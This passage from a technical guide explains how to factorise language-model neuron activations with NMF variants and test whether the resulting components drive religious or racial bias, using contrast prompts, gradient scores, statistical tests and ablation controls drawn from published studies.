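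They then amplified different sets of these neurons in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in each day's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons found only in Monday's component raised the logit for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the logits for the other six days. The neurons specific to each of the other days had the same effect on their own day, with two small exceptions, one of which was that Saturday's neurons also raised the logit for "Sunday" by 0.7.

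Shafran and colleagues also tested for the same structure across a wider range of concepts. They factorised the activations from 873 sentences into 500 components, then factorised those components' neuron weights into 200 broader ones. For each narrow component, they took the ten words it promoted most and checked how many were among the top 50 for the broad component above it. The average was 46 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma, compared with 5 per cent or less for random pairings. Broad components therefore share some effects with the narrow ones beneath them, but on average more than half of a narrow component's top ten words were missing from the broad component's list.

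If religions work like days of the week, a component for Muslims would contain some neurons specific to Islam and some for religion in general, which would also appear in a component for Christians. An analyst should therefore check which neurons the two components share before attributing a difference in treatment to all the neurons in one of them. This is only an analogy, because Shafran and colleagues did not study demographic bias.

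### What changes when the layers are stacked

Because Shafran and colleagues factorised one layer at a time, their results don't show how well semi-NMF works on a stacked matrix. The updates themselves carry over easily. Given the shared coefficients H, the weights for layer l depend only on that layer's activations:

Wₗ ← AₗHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹

The update for H needs only two totals, which a program can add up layer by layer:

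WᵀA = Σₗ WₗᵀAₗ and WᵀW = Σₗ WₗᵀWₗ

The program can therefore load one layer at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B with 10,000 token positions, this reduces the activations held in memory from 18.4 GB to about 0.6 GB.

The winner-take-all rule is harder to adapt. It is better to rescale the layers first, select the largest 1 per cent of weights across the whole stack (about 4,600 of the model's 458,752 neurons), and then count how many come from each layer. Without rescaling, layers with large activations will supply most of the selected neurons. Selecting 1 per cent within each layer avoids this, but it gives every component neurons in all 32 layers, so a group that belongs to one layer will appear to span the network.

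Assigning concepts to components also becomes harder. A component from one layer has one output vector, so the words that vector promotes can describe the component. A stacked component has a separate output vector in each layer, and the early ones mostly affect the prediction through later layers. Descriptions based on the prompts where the component is strongest are easier to interpret, but they show only what activates it.

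If the matrix has one column for each of 400 prompts, the number of components, k, needs to be much lower than in Shafran and colleagues' study. With one column per token, k can be larger, but many columns come from the same few templates.

Because semi-NMF accepts negative numbers, the analyst can also subtract shared activity before the factorisation. For each contrast pair, they could subtract the Christian prompt's column from the Muslim prompt's column and factorise the differences. This removes most of the activity that comes from the template, which would otherwise take up many of the components. The order of subtraction has to be the same for every pair, because a component can't have a negative strength. However, the group term itself differs within every pair, so control prompts are still essential to check whether the strongest components simply respond to the words "Muslim" and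 "Christian".

### Choosing between the three variants

Splitting each neuron into a positive and a negative row discourages much of the cancellation that semi-NMF allows. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, and one component contributes 3 while another contributes −3. In semi-NMF, these contributions cancel and the fit is perfect. After splitting, the reconstruction has 3 in each row, where both values should be 0, so the squared error is 18.

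Cancellation makes the coefficients misleading for attribution. A component might have large coefficients in H on every prompt about Muslims while another component cancels most of its effect on the neurons. Those coefficients could then track the bias measure even though the neurons' activations barely change.

| Variant | Negative activations | Rows for Llama-3.1-8B | Can components cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
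| Clipped NMF | Lost | 458,752 | No |
| Split NMF | Kept in separate rows | 917,504 | Only at a cost in error |
| Semi-NMF | Kept | 458,752 | Yes |

For GPT-2 and other models that use GELU without a gate, clipped NMF is the sensible default. Their activations are already close to non-negative, so clipping discards little, and the resulting components are easier to interpret. Semi-NMF without a sparsity constraint therefore offers little benefit for these models.

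For gated models such as Llama, clipping negative activations to zero discards too much. Semi-NMF with a winner-take-all rule is the better starting point because it has been tested on the feed-forward activations of such models and needs only half as many rows as split NMF. The analyst should then run split NMF on the same matrix, or on a subset of the prompts if necessary, and compare the net weights of its components with the semi-NMF weights. If a component appears only in semi-NMF, the analyst should check whether other components cancel its contributions before linking it to bias.

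## Scoring components against biased behaviour

A factorisation may return 20 components, most of which will have nothing to do with bias. To find the ones that might, the analyst needs to check whether each component responds to a demographic group, whether its strength tracks the size of the bias, and whether the biased output depends on it. These criteria are easy to confuse, and a component can meet the first while failing the other two.

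The table gives invented results for two components on five contrast pairs. The bias column is the log-probability gap on the Muslim prompt minus the gap on the Christian prompt, so a positive number means the model favours the unkind continuation more strongly for the Muslim applicant. The other columns give each component's coefficient in H on the Muslim prompt minus its coefficient on the Christian prompt.

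| Contrast pair | Difference in bias measure | Difference in component 3 | Difference in component 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

### Response to a group

The simplest score is the average difference in a component's coefficient within pairs:

D = mean of (h on the Muslim prompt − h on the Christian prompt)

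The difference in coefficients is 2.0 for component 3 and 0.4 for component 7. The scale of each row of H is arbitrary, so the analyst should divide a component's differences by the standard deviation of its coefficients over all prompts before comparing it with other components. If H has one column per token, the analyst averages each component's coefficients over the tokens in each prompt before calculating the differences.

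Martra and colleagues use a similar score for single neurons, but they take the absolute value of each pair's difference before averaging. A neuron with differences of 1 and −1 on two pairs then scores 1, the same as a neuron with differences of 1 and 1, whereas its signed average would be 0. As a result, a neuron with large, noisy activations gets a high score even if it doesn't distinguish the groups consistently.

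Martra and colleagues recognise that their score mixes neurons that push towards the stereotype with neurons that push against it, and they propose a signed version. But the sign of D only shows which prompt a component is stronger on. A component that is stronger on the Muslim prompt could still make the unkind continuation less likely, and checking this requires information about the output.

### A sign-flip test

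Even a component unrelated to religion will have an average difference slightly above or below zero. A sign-flip test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If the component doesn't distinguish the groups, each pair's difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The analyst therefore tries every combination of signs, recalculates the average for each, and finds the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

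With five pairs there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs. If all five differences have the same sign, only the original combination and the one with every sign reversed are that extreme, so p = 2/32 = 0.0625. Five pairs can never give a lower value, however large the differences are. With ten pairs whose differences all have the same sign, p = 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

The analyst is testing 20 components, though, and should correct for that. Multiplying the p-value by 20 gives 0.039, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the ten pairs goes the other way, the corrected value is above the threshold even if that pair's difference is the smallest of the ten, because p is then 4/1,024, or about 0.004, which becomes 0.078 after correction. Choosing components on the discovery prompts and testing only those on the held-out prompts requires a smaller correction, for perhaps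 three tests instead of 20.

The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but 200 pairs built from 20 templates are not. Treating them as independent will make almost any difference look significant. It is safer to flip all the pairs from one template together, which leaves 20 independent units. To check that a result extends beyond particular group terms, the analyst can flip together all the pairs that use the same two terms. Martra and colleagues' English dataset has 70 prompt pairs but only five templates for each pair of attributes, so the p-value for a component tested only on Christian and Muslim could never fall below 0.0625.

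Components 3 and 7 both have five positive differences, so both get p = 0.0625. The test can't distinguish a component that responds only to the word "Muslim" from one involved in the bias. With enough pairs, a component that responds only to the word will pass easily.

### Tracking the size of the bias

The second score is the correlation, across pairs, between the difference in the component and the difference in the bias measure. Write d for the first and b for the second, with d̄ and b̄ for their averages:

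r = Σ (d − d̄)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (d − d̄)² × Σ (b − b̄)² )

For component 7 this is 0.58/√(0.24 × 1.5), or about 0.97, and for component 3 it is about −0.04. Component 3 is much stronger on every Muslim prompt, but by roughly the same amount whether the bias is small or large, as expected of a component for the word "Muslim".

Flipping signs only tests whether an average is zero, so a correlation needs a different test. The analyst can shuffle the bias differences among the pairs and recalculate r. Five pairs have 120 orderings, and only two of them give component 7 a correlation as strong as 0.97 (two rather than one because its differences on pairs 3 and 4 are equal). The p-value is 2/120, or about 0.017, and multiplying by the number of components tested raises it to 0.33. So even a correlation of 0.97 is weak evidence with five pairs and 20 components.

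A high correlation can also come from the templates. Suppose job interview prompts produce more bias than prompts about train times, and a component responds to the word "Muslim" more strongly near words about work. Both differences will then be larger for the job interview prompts, so they will correlate even if the component contributes nothing to the bias. Calculating r within each topic helps if there are enough pairs.

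A strong negative correlation also deserves attention. It means that the bias is largest when the component is weak, so the component may counteract the stereotype.

### Dependence of the output

For the third question, the analyst needs to know how the output would change if the component were stronger or weaker. A gradient gives an estimate. For each neuron i, the gradient of the log-probability gap g is the rate at which g changes as the activation aᵢ changes. Raising the component's coefficient h by a small amount raises each activation in proportion to its neuron weight wᵢ, so:

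∂g/∂h = w₁ ∂g/∂a₁ + w₂ ∂g/∂a₂ + … = w · ∇g

A component's projection is the dot product of the gradient and the component's neuron weights. Suppose component 7 has weights of 2, 1 and 1 on three neurons whose gradients are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Its projection is 0.8. If its coefficient is on average 0.4 higher on the Muslim prompts, component 7 accounts for roughly 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 of the average bias difference of 0.9. If component 3 has a coefficient difference of 2.0 but a projection of 0.01, it accounts for only 0.02.

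One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for every neuron in every layer, so scoring all 20 components takes little more computation than scoring one. The neuron weights must be in their original units for this calculation. Each token position has its own gradient, so the contributions from all positions must be added together.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, have already built a gradient-based method for tracing a model's computation through its feed-forward neurons. They found that these neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features.

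The estimate has two weaknesses. First, a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and removing a component may be a large one. Second, adding up the contributions from all the stacked layers counts some effects twice. Part of the difference in layer 10, for example, exists only because of the difference in layer 3, and the gradient for layer 3 already includes its effects on later layers. The projection can therefore rank components for an ablation test, but it can't replace the test.

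### How far the three answers diverge

Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, compared similar measures in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using BBQ-style questions in four languages. At each layer, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish questions followed by the correct answer from the same questions followed by the stereotyped one. In Llama, the classifier did best at layer 15. They also estimated each layer's influence on the answer by multiplying the gradient by the difference in activations between two versions of a prompt. This influence was greatest at the last layer in all three models. The classifier's best layer came earlier, by 36 to 53 per cent of the model's depth.

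A late peak in influence is partly expected, because the model calculates its output from the residual stream after the last layer. Their results for individual SAE features are more informative. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers, then removed them one at a time and measured bias on another benchmark. Removal reduced bias in only 43 to 63 per cent of the tests, depending on the set of SAEs. For disability, removing the selected features increased bias by 0.280 on average with one set of SAEs for Llama, but reduced it by 0.090 with a set for Gemma. The difference in a feature's activation was therefore a poor predictor of whether removing the feature would increase or reduce bias.

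In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) compared two ways of choosing which features to remove. They gave the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or professions and asked it to write a label after each, such as one of four races. They measured accuracy for names, which have a reasonably correct answer in their dataset. Since professions have no such answer, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's labels were from an even split. For a third kind of label, the education a profession requires, they compared the model's answers with US labour statistics.

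The correlation method selects the SAE features whose activations correlate most strongly with a demographic label, so it measures whether a feature responds to a group. The attribution method selects the features with the largest estimated effect on the probability of the model's answer, using gradients averaged between zero and the actual activation. For each method, the top 100 features per layer were set to zero. The table shows the resulting change in bias when the model labels professions.

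| Task used to select features | Bias measured | Attribution | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Race | −34.2% | +23.6% |
| Race of professions | Race | −23.1% | +11.1% |
| Gender of names | Gender | −6.1% | −4.4% |
| Gender of professions | Gender | −3.5% | +0.6% |
| Education for professions | Education | +75.5% | −30.7% |

For race, removing the features that respond to a group made the bias worse, while removing those that affect the answer reduced it. In the first row, removing features selected by attribution lowered the accuracy on names only from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent. Removing features selected by correlation on race and professions cut the accuracy on names to 81.1 per cent. Removing only the features that both methods selected nearly doubled the bias for the race of names, from 0.910 to 1.784.

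In the education task, by contrast, the model answered "Bachelor" in nearly every case after Shan and Mueller removed the attribution features. The share of bachelor's degrees in its answers for teachers rose from 75 to 100 per cent. This is probably because the method looks for features that support whatever answer the model gives, including those the model needs to tell professions apart. This is a good reason to take the gradient of a bias measure, such as the gap between an unkind and a kind continuation, and compare it across a contrast pair.

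Several results weaken the case for attribution. Removing the features chosen by attribution raised perplexity, here a measure of how irregular the output text is, by about 30 per cent on average, compared with 4 per cent for those chosen by correlation. When the label came before the item instead of after it, every method increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. The choice of method made little difference on Winogender, a test of whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to resolve pronouns. Accuracy on examples that contradict a stereotype rose from 69.6 per cent to 79.6 with attribution and 78.6 with correlation.

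All of these are SAE features rather than NMF components, but they give strong reason to calculate all three scores and to be suspicious of a component that does well only on the first.

### Combining NMF and gradients in image classifiers

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) combined NMF with gradients to find biases in image classifiers. They use "bias" to mean reliance on a misleading cue. For example, most training pictures of waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset have water in the background, so a model may learn to recognise the water instead of the bird.

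For each class, they cut patches from the pictures that the model assigned to it and recorded the activations in the last layer before classification. NMF split these activations into ten components. For each misclassified picture, they then moved the activations a step in the direction that would correct the mistake, replaced any negative values, and recalculated the picture's coefficients with the neuron weights fixed.

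The idea is that a waterbird misclassified as a landbird still looks like a waterbird, and what it lacks is the water. Correcting the mistake should therefore switch on the component for water. For a landbird misclassified as a waterbird, the correction should switch that component off. The score is the average of two net rates:

S = ½ × (rate of switching on for missed waterbirds + rate of switching off for false waterbirds)

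If a component switches on for 14 of 20 missed waterbirds and off for 6 of 10 false ones, with no switches the other way, its score is (0.7 + 0.6)/2 = 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat any component that scores above 0.55 as a bias component, because components above that score in the Waterbirds dataset consistently showed mostly background.

Removing these components from the activations raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of Waterbirds pictures from 45.9 to 63.8 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen components gave 43.7 per cent, so the improvement depended on the choice of components.

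In their other main test, which is closer to demographic bias, the model has to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Hair colour is correlated with gender in the training pictures. Accuracy for the worst group rose from 43.4 to 53.8 per cent. Random removal gave 45.4 per cent, but with a spread of 17.9 points across runs, so this comparison is much less convincing. The components were also only weakly correlated with gender, at 0.163 on average against 0.124 for other components, and the patches that activated them most strongly mainly showed the shape and length of hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that gender is spread over a whole face, while a patch can only capture local signs of it.

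Much of this doesn't carry over to language models. The score requires correctly labelled pictures and enough mistakes by the model, whereas the story about a job applicant has no correct ending. BBQ questions do have correct answers, but the best current models make too few mistakes on them. The method also uses a single layer, just before the output, whose activations are never negative. In a stacked matrix, most layers affect the output through later ones, and gated blocks produce negative activations. A bird and its background occupy different parts of a picture, but a religion and a stereotype about it may depend on the same tokens, which makes them harder to separate. The threshold of 0.55 applies only to these experiments.

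Recalculating the coefficients is worth borrowing, though. If two components share many neurons, the projection w · ∇g can give both a high score for the same effect. Solving for all the coefficients together after a small gradient step divides the change among the components. Any study of language models should also copy the control of removing random components.

### Inspecting a component

Scores narrow the list of components, but the analyst still needs to examine what a high-scoring component does. The factorisation provides the tokens where the component is strongest, the neurons it contains, and the words its output makes more likely.

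To find a component's top tokens, the analyst sorts the columns of its row of H by strength, then reads the 20 or so strongest tokens in context, including some from control prompts. A component whose list consists of "Muslim", "Sikh" and "Christian" is probably about religion in general. One that is strongest at "thought", and only when the applicant is Muslim, is more interesting. The analyst should see both versions of each prompt. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* ranked 239,616 neurons in Gemma-2-2B by differences in activation and gradient, and found that top neurons could seem to respond to unrelated things on a single prompt but sometimes made sense when compared across slightly different prompts.

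To find a component's top neurons, the analyst lists the largest weights for each layer in the component's column of W, leaving out neurons that are prominent in most components. The layers these neurons are in are weak evidence about where bias arises. D'Souza found that 33 of the 200 highest-scoring feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 came from layer 4 and only 11 from the last layer, while Martra and colleagues found their strongest signal in the last layer of every model they tested. The two studies used different models and scores and measured in different places, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither gives a general rule.

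Finding the words that a component promotes takes one more calculation, which starts from its output vector in each layer l:

fₗ = Vₗwₗ

Here Vₗ is the layer's output projection and wₗ holds the component's weights in that layer, in the original units. The model scores each token by multiplying its final residual vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token. Applying this matrix to fₗ, a technique known as the logit lens, shows which tokens the component would make more or less likely if later layers did not act on its output.

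Any direction, even a random one, has a list of closest words, so the analyst needs to know how good a match chance would produce. Tumurchuluun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each SAE feature and its closest token, and did the same for random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99 per cent of random directions had a best match below 0.078. With one set of SAEs, only 4.8 per cent of the selected features at layer 11 exceeded this level, compared with 74.7 per cent at layer 31. Word lists for early layers are therefore mostly unreliable.

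Stacking makes chance matches more likely. Twenty components across 32 layers give 640 vectors, and about six of them would pass a 1 per cent threshold by chance. Random directions may also be too easy a baseline, since every fₗ is a combination of the model's own output vectors. Shuffling the weights in wₗ among the layer's neurons and repeating the calculation gives a fairer one.

A description that matches a social category doesn't show that a component contributes to bias. Of 139 features with published descriptions in Tumurchuluun and colleagues' study, 123 matched the social category used to select them, yet removing features sometimes reduced bias and sometimes increased it. An effect on bias also doesn't show that a component encodes a demographic association. The features that Shan and Mueller highlighted as driving bias responded to dates, programming syntax and technical language.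 They interpret these as signs of formality that the model associates with competence, and so with certain groups. That could be right, but the prompts asked for rigidly formatted lists, so features for code and formatting may just have helped the model produce them.

It would help to have someone describe the components without knowing their scores, because an analyst who knows that a component correlates with bias will probably find something suspicious in its top tokens.

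### The closest work on language models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the whole method to demographic bias. The nearest equivalent for language is probably *TaCo* (Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that predict a person's occupation from a short biography. Jourdan and colleagues factorised the final vector that represents each biography, using principal component analysis and two related methods, and trained a second classifier to predict gender from the same vector. They then varied each component's coefficients and measured how much the gender and occupation predictions changed. They chose to remove the components that had a large effect on gender relative to their effect on occupation.

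Scoring every component twice, as Jourdan and colleagues did, is also useful for contrast pairs, although they wanted to remove gender information rather than find the source of unequal treatment, and their components aren't groups of neurons. The analyst could calculate w · ∇g first for the bias measure, then for the correct answer on the control prompts, such as the departure time of the Muslim passenger's train. A component that matters for the bias measure but hardly at all for the correct answer is a better candidate for ablation than one that matters for both.

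## Testing components by changing their neurons

A component may be stronger on prompts about Muslims and correlate closely with the bias measure, yet have no effect on how the model continues the story. To test whether it has an effect, the analyst changes the activations of the component's neurons while the model runs, then measures the bias again.

### What to change

The simplest test is to set the activations of the component's highest-weighted neurons, say the top 50, to zero at every token. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a search for neurons linked to invented references, uses a hook on the input to each layer's output projection to multiply the chosen activations by a factor β, where 0 removes a neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its activation.

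Zeroing a neuron also removes whatever it contributes to other components. In the four-neuron example of NMF, the activations on prompt 2 were 4, 1, 2 and 4. Component 1 had weights of 2, 0, 1 and 1 and a strength of 2, so it contributed 4, 0, 2 and 2. Zeroing its three neurons leaves 0, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting only its contribution leaves 0, 1, 0 and 2, because half of the last neuron's activation belongs to component 2.

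With an adjustable strength, the subtraction is:

aᵢ′ = aᵢ − (1 − β) × h × wᵢ

Here h is the component's strength at that token and wᵢ is the neuron's weight in its original units. For new prompts, the analyst keeps W fixed and estimates h from the activations.

Jourdan and colleagues removed components by deleting their columns from the factorisation. Rebuilding a language model's activations from the 19 remaining NMF components would also discard whatever the factorisation failed to fit. Subtracting the component's contribution from the original activations keeps that part, so it is the better test of a component. Zeroing the top neurons is still worth doing because most published studies do something similar.

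### The replacement value

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a neuron's activation, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. A common alternative, mean ablation, replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting an activation into its average and its departure from that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the departure.

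With contrast pairs, a third option is to give the neuron the activation it has on the other prompt in the pair. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this as its main method because setting neurons to zero or to an average can put them into states the model never produces by itself.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these options on one scale. Let a be the activation on the prompt, a* the activation on its partner, and m the midpoint between them. Replacing a with a value v then amounts to a dose of:

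λ = 2(m − v) / (a* − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner prompt. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the Muslim prompt and 1 on the Christian prompt. Setting it to zero on the Muslim prompt is a dose of −2, which goes past the Christian value. If the activations are 11 and 9, the difference is the same, but setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −10. Ahmad and colleagues found that the effects on later neurons were roughly proportional to the dose between 1 and −1 and levelled off beyond that range. Zeroing a neuron that is strongly active on both prompts may therefore reveal little about its role in how the model treats them differently.

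For a component, the partner's value means replacing its strength on the Muslim prompt with its strength on the Christian prompt:

aᵢ′ = aᵢ − wᵢ × (h on the Muslim prompt − h on the Christian prompt)

Replacement is the best main test for contrast pairs, and its result can be compared with the gradient estimate. In the earlier example, component 7 accounted for an estimated 0.32 of an average bias difference of 0.9, so replacement should reduce the difference to about 0.58. If the difference falls only to 0.85, the estimate was wrong or another part of the model has compensated.

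Mean ablation is a useful second check, though how much its results differ from those of zero ablation depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applied both methods to units that respond to grammar. The resulting losses in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, where average activations were close to zero, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2, where they often weren't.

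### Varying the strength

If a component contributes to bias, weakening it should have a smaller effect than removing it, and strengthening it should usually have the opposite effect. The analyst can test this with β at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. A steady trend across these settings is better evidence than a single result at zero, which could come from damage to the model.

Even neurons that predict a behaviour well need this test, as studies of hallucination show. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons associated with hallucination and scaled their activations to test whether they cause it. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) scaled such neurons in three models by five factors between 0 and 3, using 200 held-out questions for each subject area. The neurons' activity predicted hallucination reliably, but setting it to zero changed the hallucination rate by only 0.0019 (p = 0.316).

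*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found a significant effect from suppressing seven to nine neurons labelled as hallucination neurons, and suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce it. But suppression lowered the judged accuracy of the answers, and removing a cause of hallucination should raise it. A significant effect shows that the neurons affect the output, but it doesn't establish that they do what their label suggests.

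### Random groups for comparison

Changing any group of neurons will usually change the output a little, so without a comparison with random neurons, the whole effect could be wrongly attributed to the selected ones. In the study of grammar units, mean ablation of the selected 1 per cent reduced accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by 7.88 per cent, while ablating random units the same way reduced it by 5.82 per cent.

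The random group has to resemble the component. Most neurons barely activate on any given prompt, so zeroing 50 of them at random has very little effect, and almost any active group will seem important next to that. For each neuron in the component, the analyst should pick another from the same layer with a similar average contribution to the residual stream, |aᵢ| × ‖vᵢ‖.

Comparing the component with one random group of neurons isn't enough. If three of 199 random groups reduce the bias at least as much as the component does, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* repeats its random control five times, and with five groups the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 0.17.

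Another useful control comes from *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), a study of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse. The study removes more and more random neurons until the damage matches that from removing the chosen ones. For bias, this would give a result such as "removing these 50 neurons has the same effect on bias as removing 2,000 random ones", which is easier to interpret than a p-value.

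Subtracting a component needs a slightly different control. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, uses controls that keep the size and position of each change but remove its relation to what the model computed, for example by flipping signs at random. For a component, this would mean changing each neuron by the same amount as the subtraction does, but randomly up or down. If this reduces the bias just as much, the component's particular pattern of neurons does not explain the effect.

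### Measuring the result

The main measure is the difference in the log-probability gap on held-out contrast pairs, but the analyst should also report the gap for each prompt. For example, if the gap is 1.1 for the Muslim applicant and 0.2 for the Christian applicant, and ablation raises only the Christian applicant's gap, to 1.1, the difference disappears because the model's output is now equally unfavourable to both.

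A damaged model can also appear less biased because it no longer follows the prompt. The control prompts help detect this damage. If the model no longer completes the sentence about the train with "noon", the ablation has removed more than bias. The analyst should also measure perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on general benchmarks. The damage varies widely between models. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 1.51 points in an OLMo model, 4.41 in a Gemma model and 10.29 in a Llama model.

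The model has to score clearly above chance on the benchmarks. Martra and colleagues left out several on which Llama-3.2-1B was close to chance, because they couldn't have told real damage from noise there.

### Why it is hard to interpret changes to several layers

A stacked component usually has neurons in several layers, and changing the early ones alters the input to the later ones. Suppose a neuron in layer 20 has an activation of 4, of which the component contributes 3. If subtracting the component in layer 5 already lowers this activation to 1, subtracting another 3 in layer 20 leaves −2 instead of the intended 1. To avoid this, the analyst can calculate the intended values from an unmodified run and set the activations to those values.

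Neurons outside the component will still respond when the component's neurons are changed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts and sometimes overcorrected. A component may therefore have contributed to the bias in the unmodified model even if removing it leaves the bias unchanged.

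Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation is already present in the undamaged model, rather than switching on in response to damage. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. Of 81 later neurons and directions that these could influence, 68 responded in proportion to changes in the main neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. They also opposed it in the unmodified model, so weakening the signal weakened the opposition. This explanation is convincing for their task, but they chose the later neurons for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

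Neighbouring layers also oppose each other in normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer's addition partly reversed the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this effect.

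If neurons in layer 12 add something and neurons in layer 13 remove part of it, both sets are active together, and NMF may put them in the same stacked component. Removing the whole component could then have little effect, while removing only the layer 13 neurons could increase the bias.

The analyst can test whether a component's early-layer and late-layer neurons have independent effects by changing each group alone and then both together. Suppose changing either group alone reduces the bias difference by 0.3. If the effects are independent, changing both should reduce it by 0.6. A reduction of 0.35 suggests that the late neurons mostly pass on the early neurons' effect, and a reduction of 0.8 suggests that each group partly compensates when only the other is changed.

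*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses a similar idea to find attention heads that act as backups in GPT-2. It ablates the main heads first, then measures how much each candidate head contributes. Ranking the backups this way scored 0.94 to 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.60 to 0.75 for ablating heads one at a time. The same procedure could show which neurons outside a component take over when the component is ablated.

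### Reversals in the direction of bias

Tests on neurons found by other methods suggest what to expect from a component. Martra and colleagues ranked neurons by their unsigned score, the average absolute difference in activation between the two prompts in a pair, in two Llama 3.2 models and Salamandra-2B, which has a strong emphasis on Spanish. The final layer had the highest average score in every case and held 54 to 80 per cent of the 200 highest-scoring neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, 37.5 to 69 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B and 79 to 94 per cent in Salamandra. But when they measured the gate or the up-projection separately, the top 50 neurons came from 12 to 22 different layers. The apparent location of the bias therefore depended on where they measured activation.

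They then zeroed between 1 and 40 of the highest-scoring neurons and ran BBQ. The table shows the scores for religion in English, where positive scores mean the answers favour the stereotype.

| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
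| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

Zeroing five neurons in the smaller model reduced bias on the ambiguous questions, but zeroing 40 increased it. In the larger model, zeroing 20 reversed the direction of bias on the questions with a stated answer. Martra and colleagues attribute this to the score having no sign. Tumurchuluun and colleagues saw similarly mixed effects when they removed SAE features.

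The generated text was just as unpredictable. Given the prompt "A Black man was walking at night as a police officer approached", the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B wrote that the officer threatened to shoot. With five neurons for race and ethnicity zeroed, it wrote that the officer wanted to search the man. But zeroing the same five neurons introduced open hostility into a story about a Latino family's new neighbours. Martra and colleagues picked these examples to show the range of outcomes, so the examples don't indicate how common each outcome is.

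Some of the reversals may be noise. BBQ has only 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so as few as five answers switching from the stereotype to its opposite would produce the drop from 5.33 to 3.67 per cent. Martra and colleagues point out that the overall scores for the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions in six of eight experiments on the smaller model. If the directions were random and independent, this would happen in at least six of eight experiments about 14 per cent of the time. The experiments did not test changes to random groups of neurons, which would have shown how much the scores move regardless of which neurons are changed.

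The neurons were also less specific to each category than Martra and colleagues suggest. In the Llama models, the neurons shared by two categories made up 20 to 32 per cent of those selected for either or both. If the two lists are of equal length, 34 to 49 per cent of each list is also in the other, whereas the paper concludes that about two thirds or more of each category's neurons are unique to it. In Salamandra, zeroing five neurons selected for age changed the Spanish religion score on ambiguous questions from −9.72 to −14.81 per cent.

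Zeroing 5 or 20 neurons had little effect on Llama-3.2-1B's general ability. Across five benchmarks and four experiments, the model kept an average of 99.49 per cent of its original performance, with a range of 97.93 to 101.34 per cent. These figures don't cover the 40-neuron test. Percentages of the original score also make losses look small when the model starts close to chance. In the worst result, its score fell 0.77 points from 37.2 per cent on a science test where guessing would give 25 per cent, so it lost about 6 per cent of its advantage over guessing.

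### Large differences in activation with little effect

The highest-scoring neuron for religion in Llama-3.2-1B scored 32 per cent higher than the next, yet zeroing it changed the overall BBQ bias score by only 0.12 points on ambiguous questions. The model produced exactly the same text as before for five of nine test prompts. Martra and colleagues take this as a sign that the rest of the network compensates. The neuron may instead respond to religion but have little influence on the answers.

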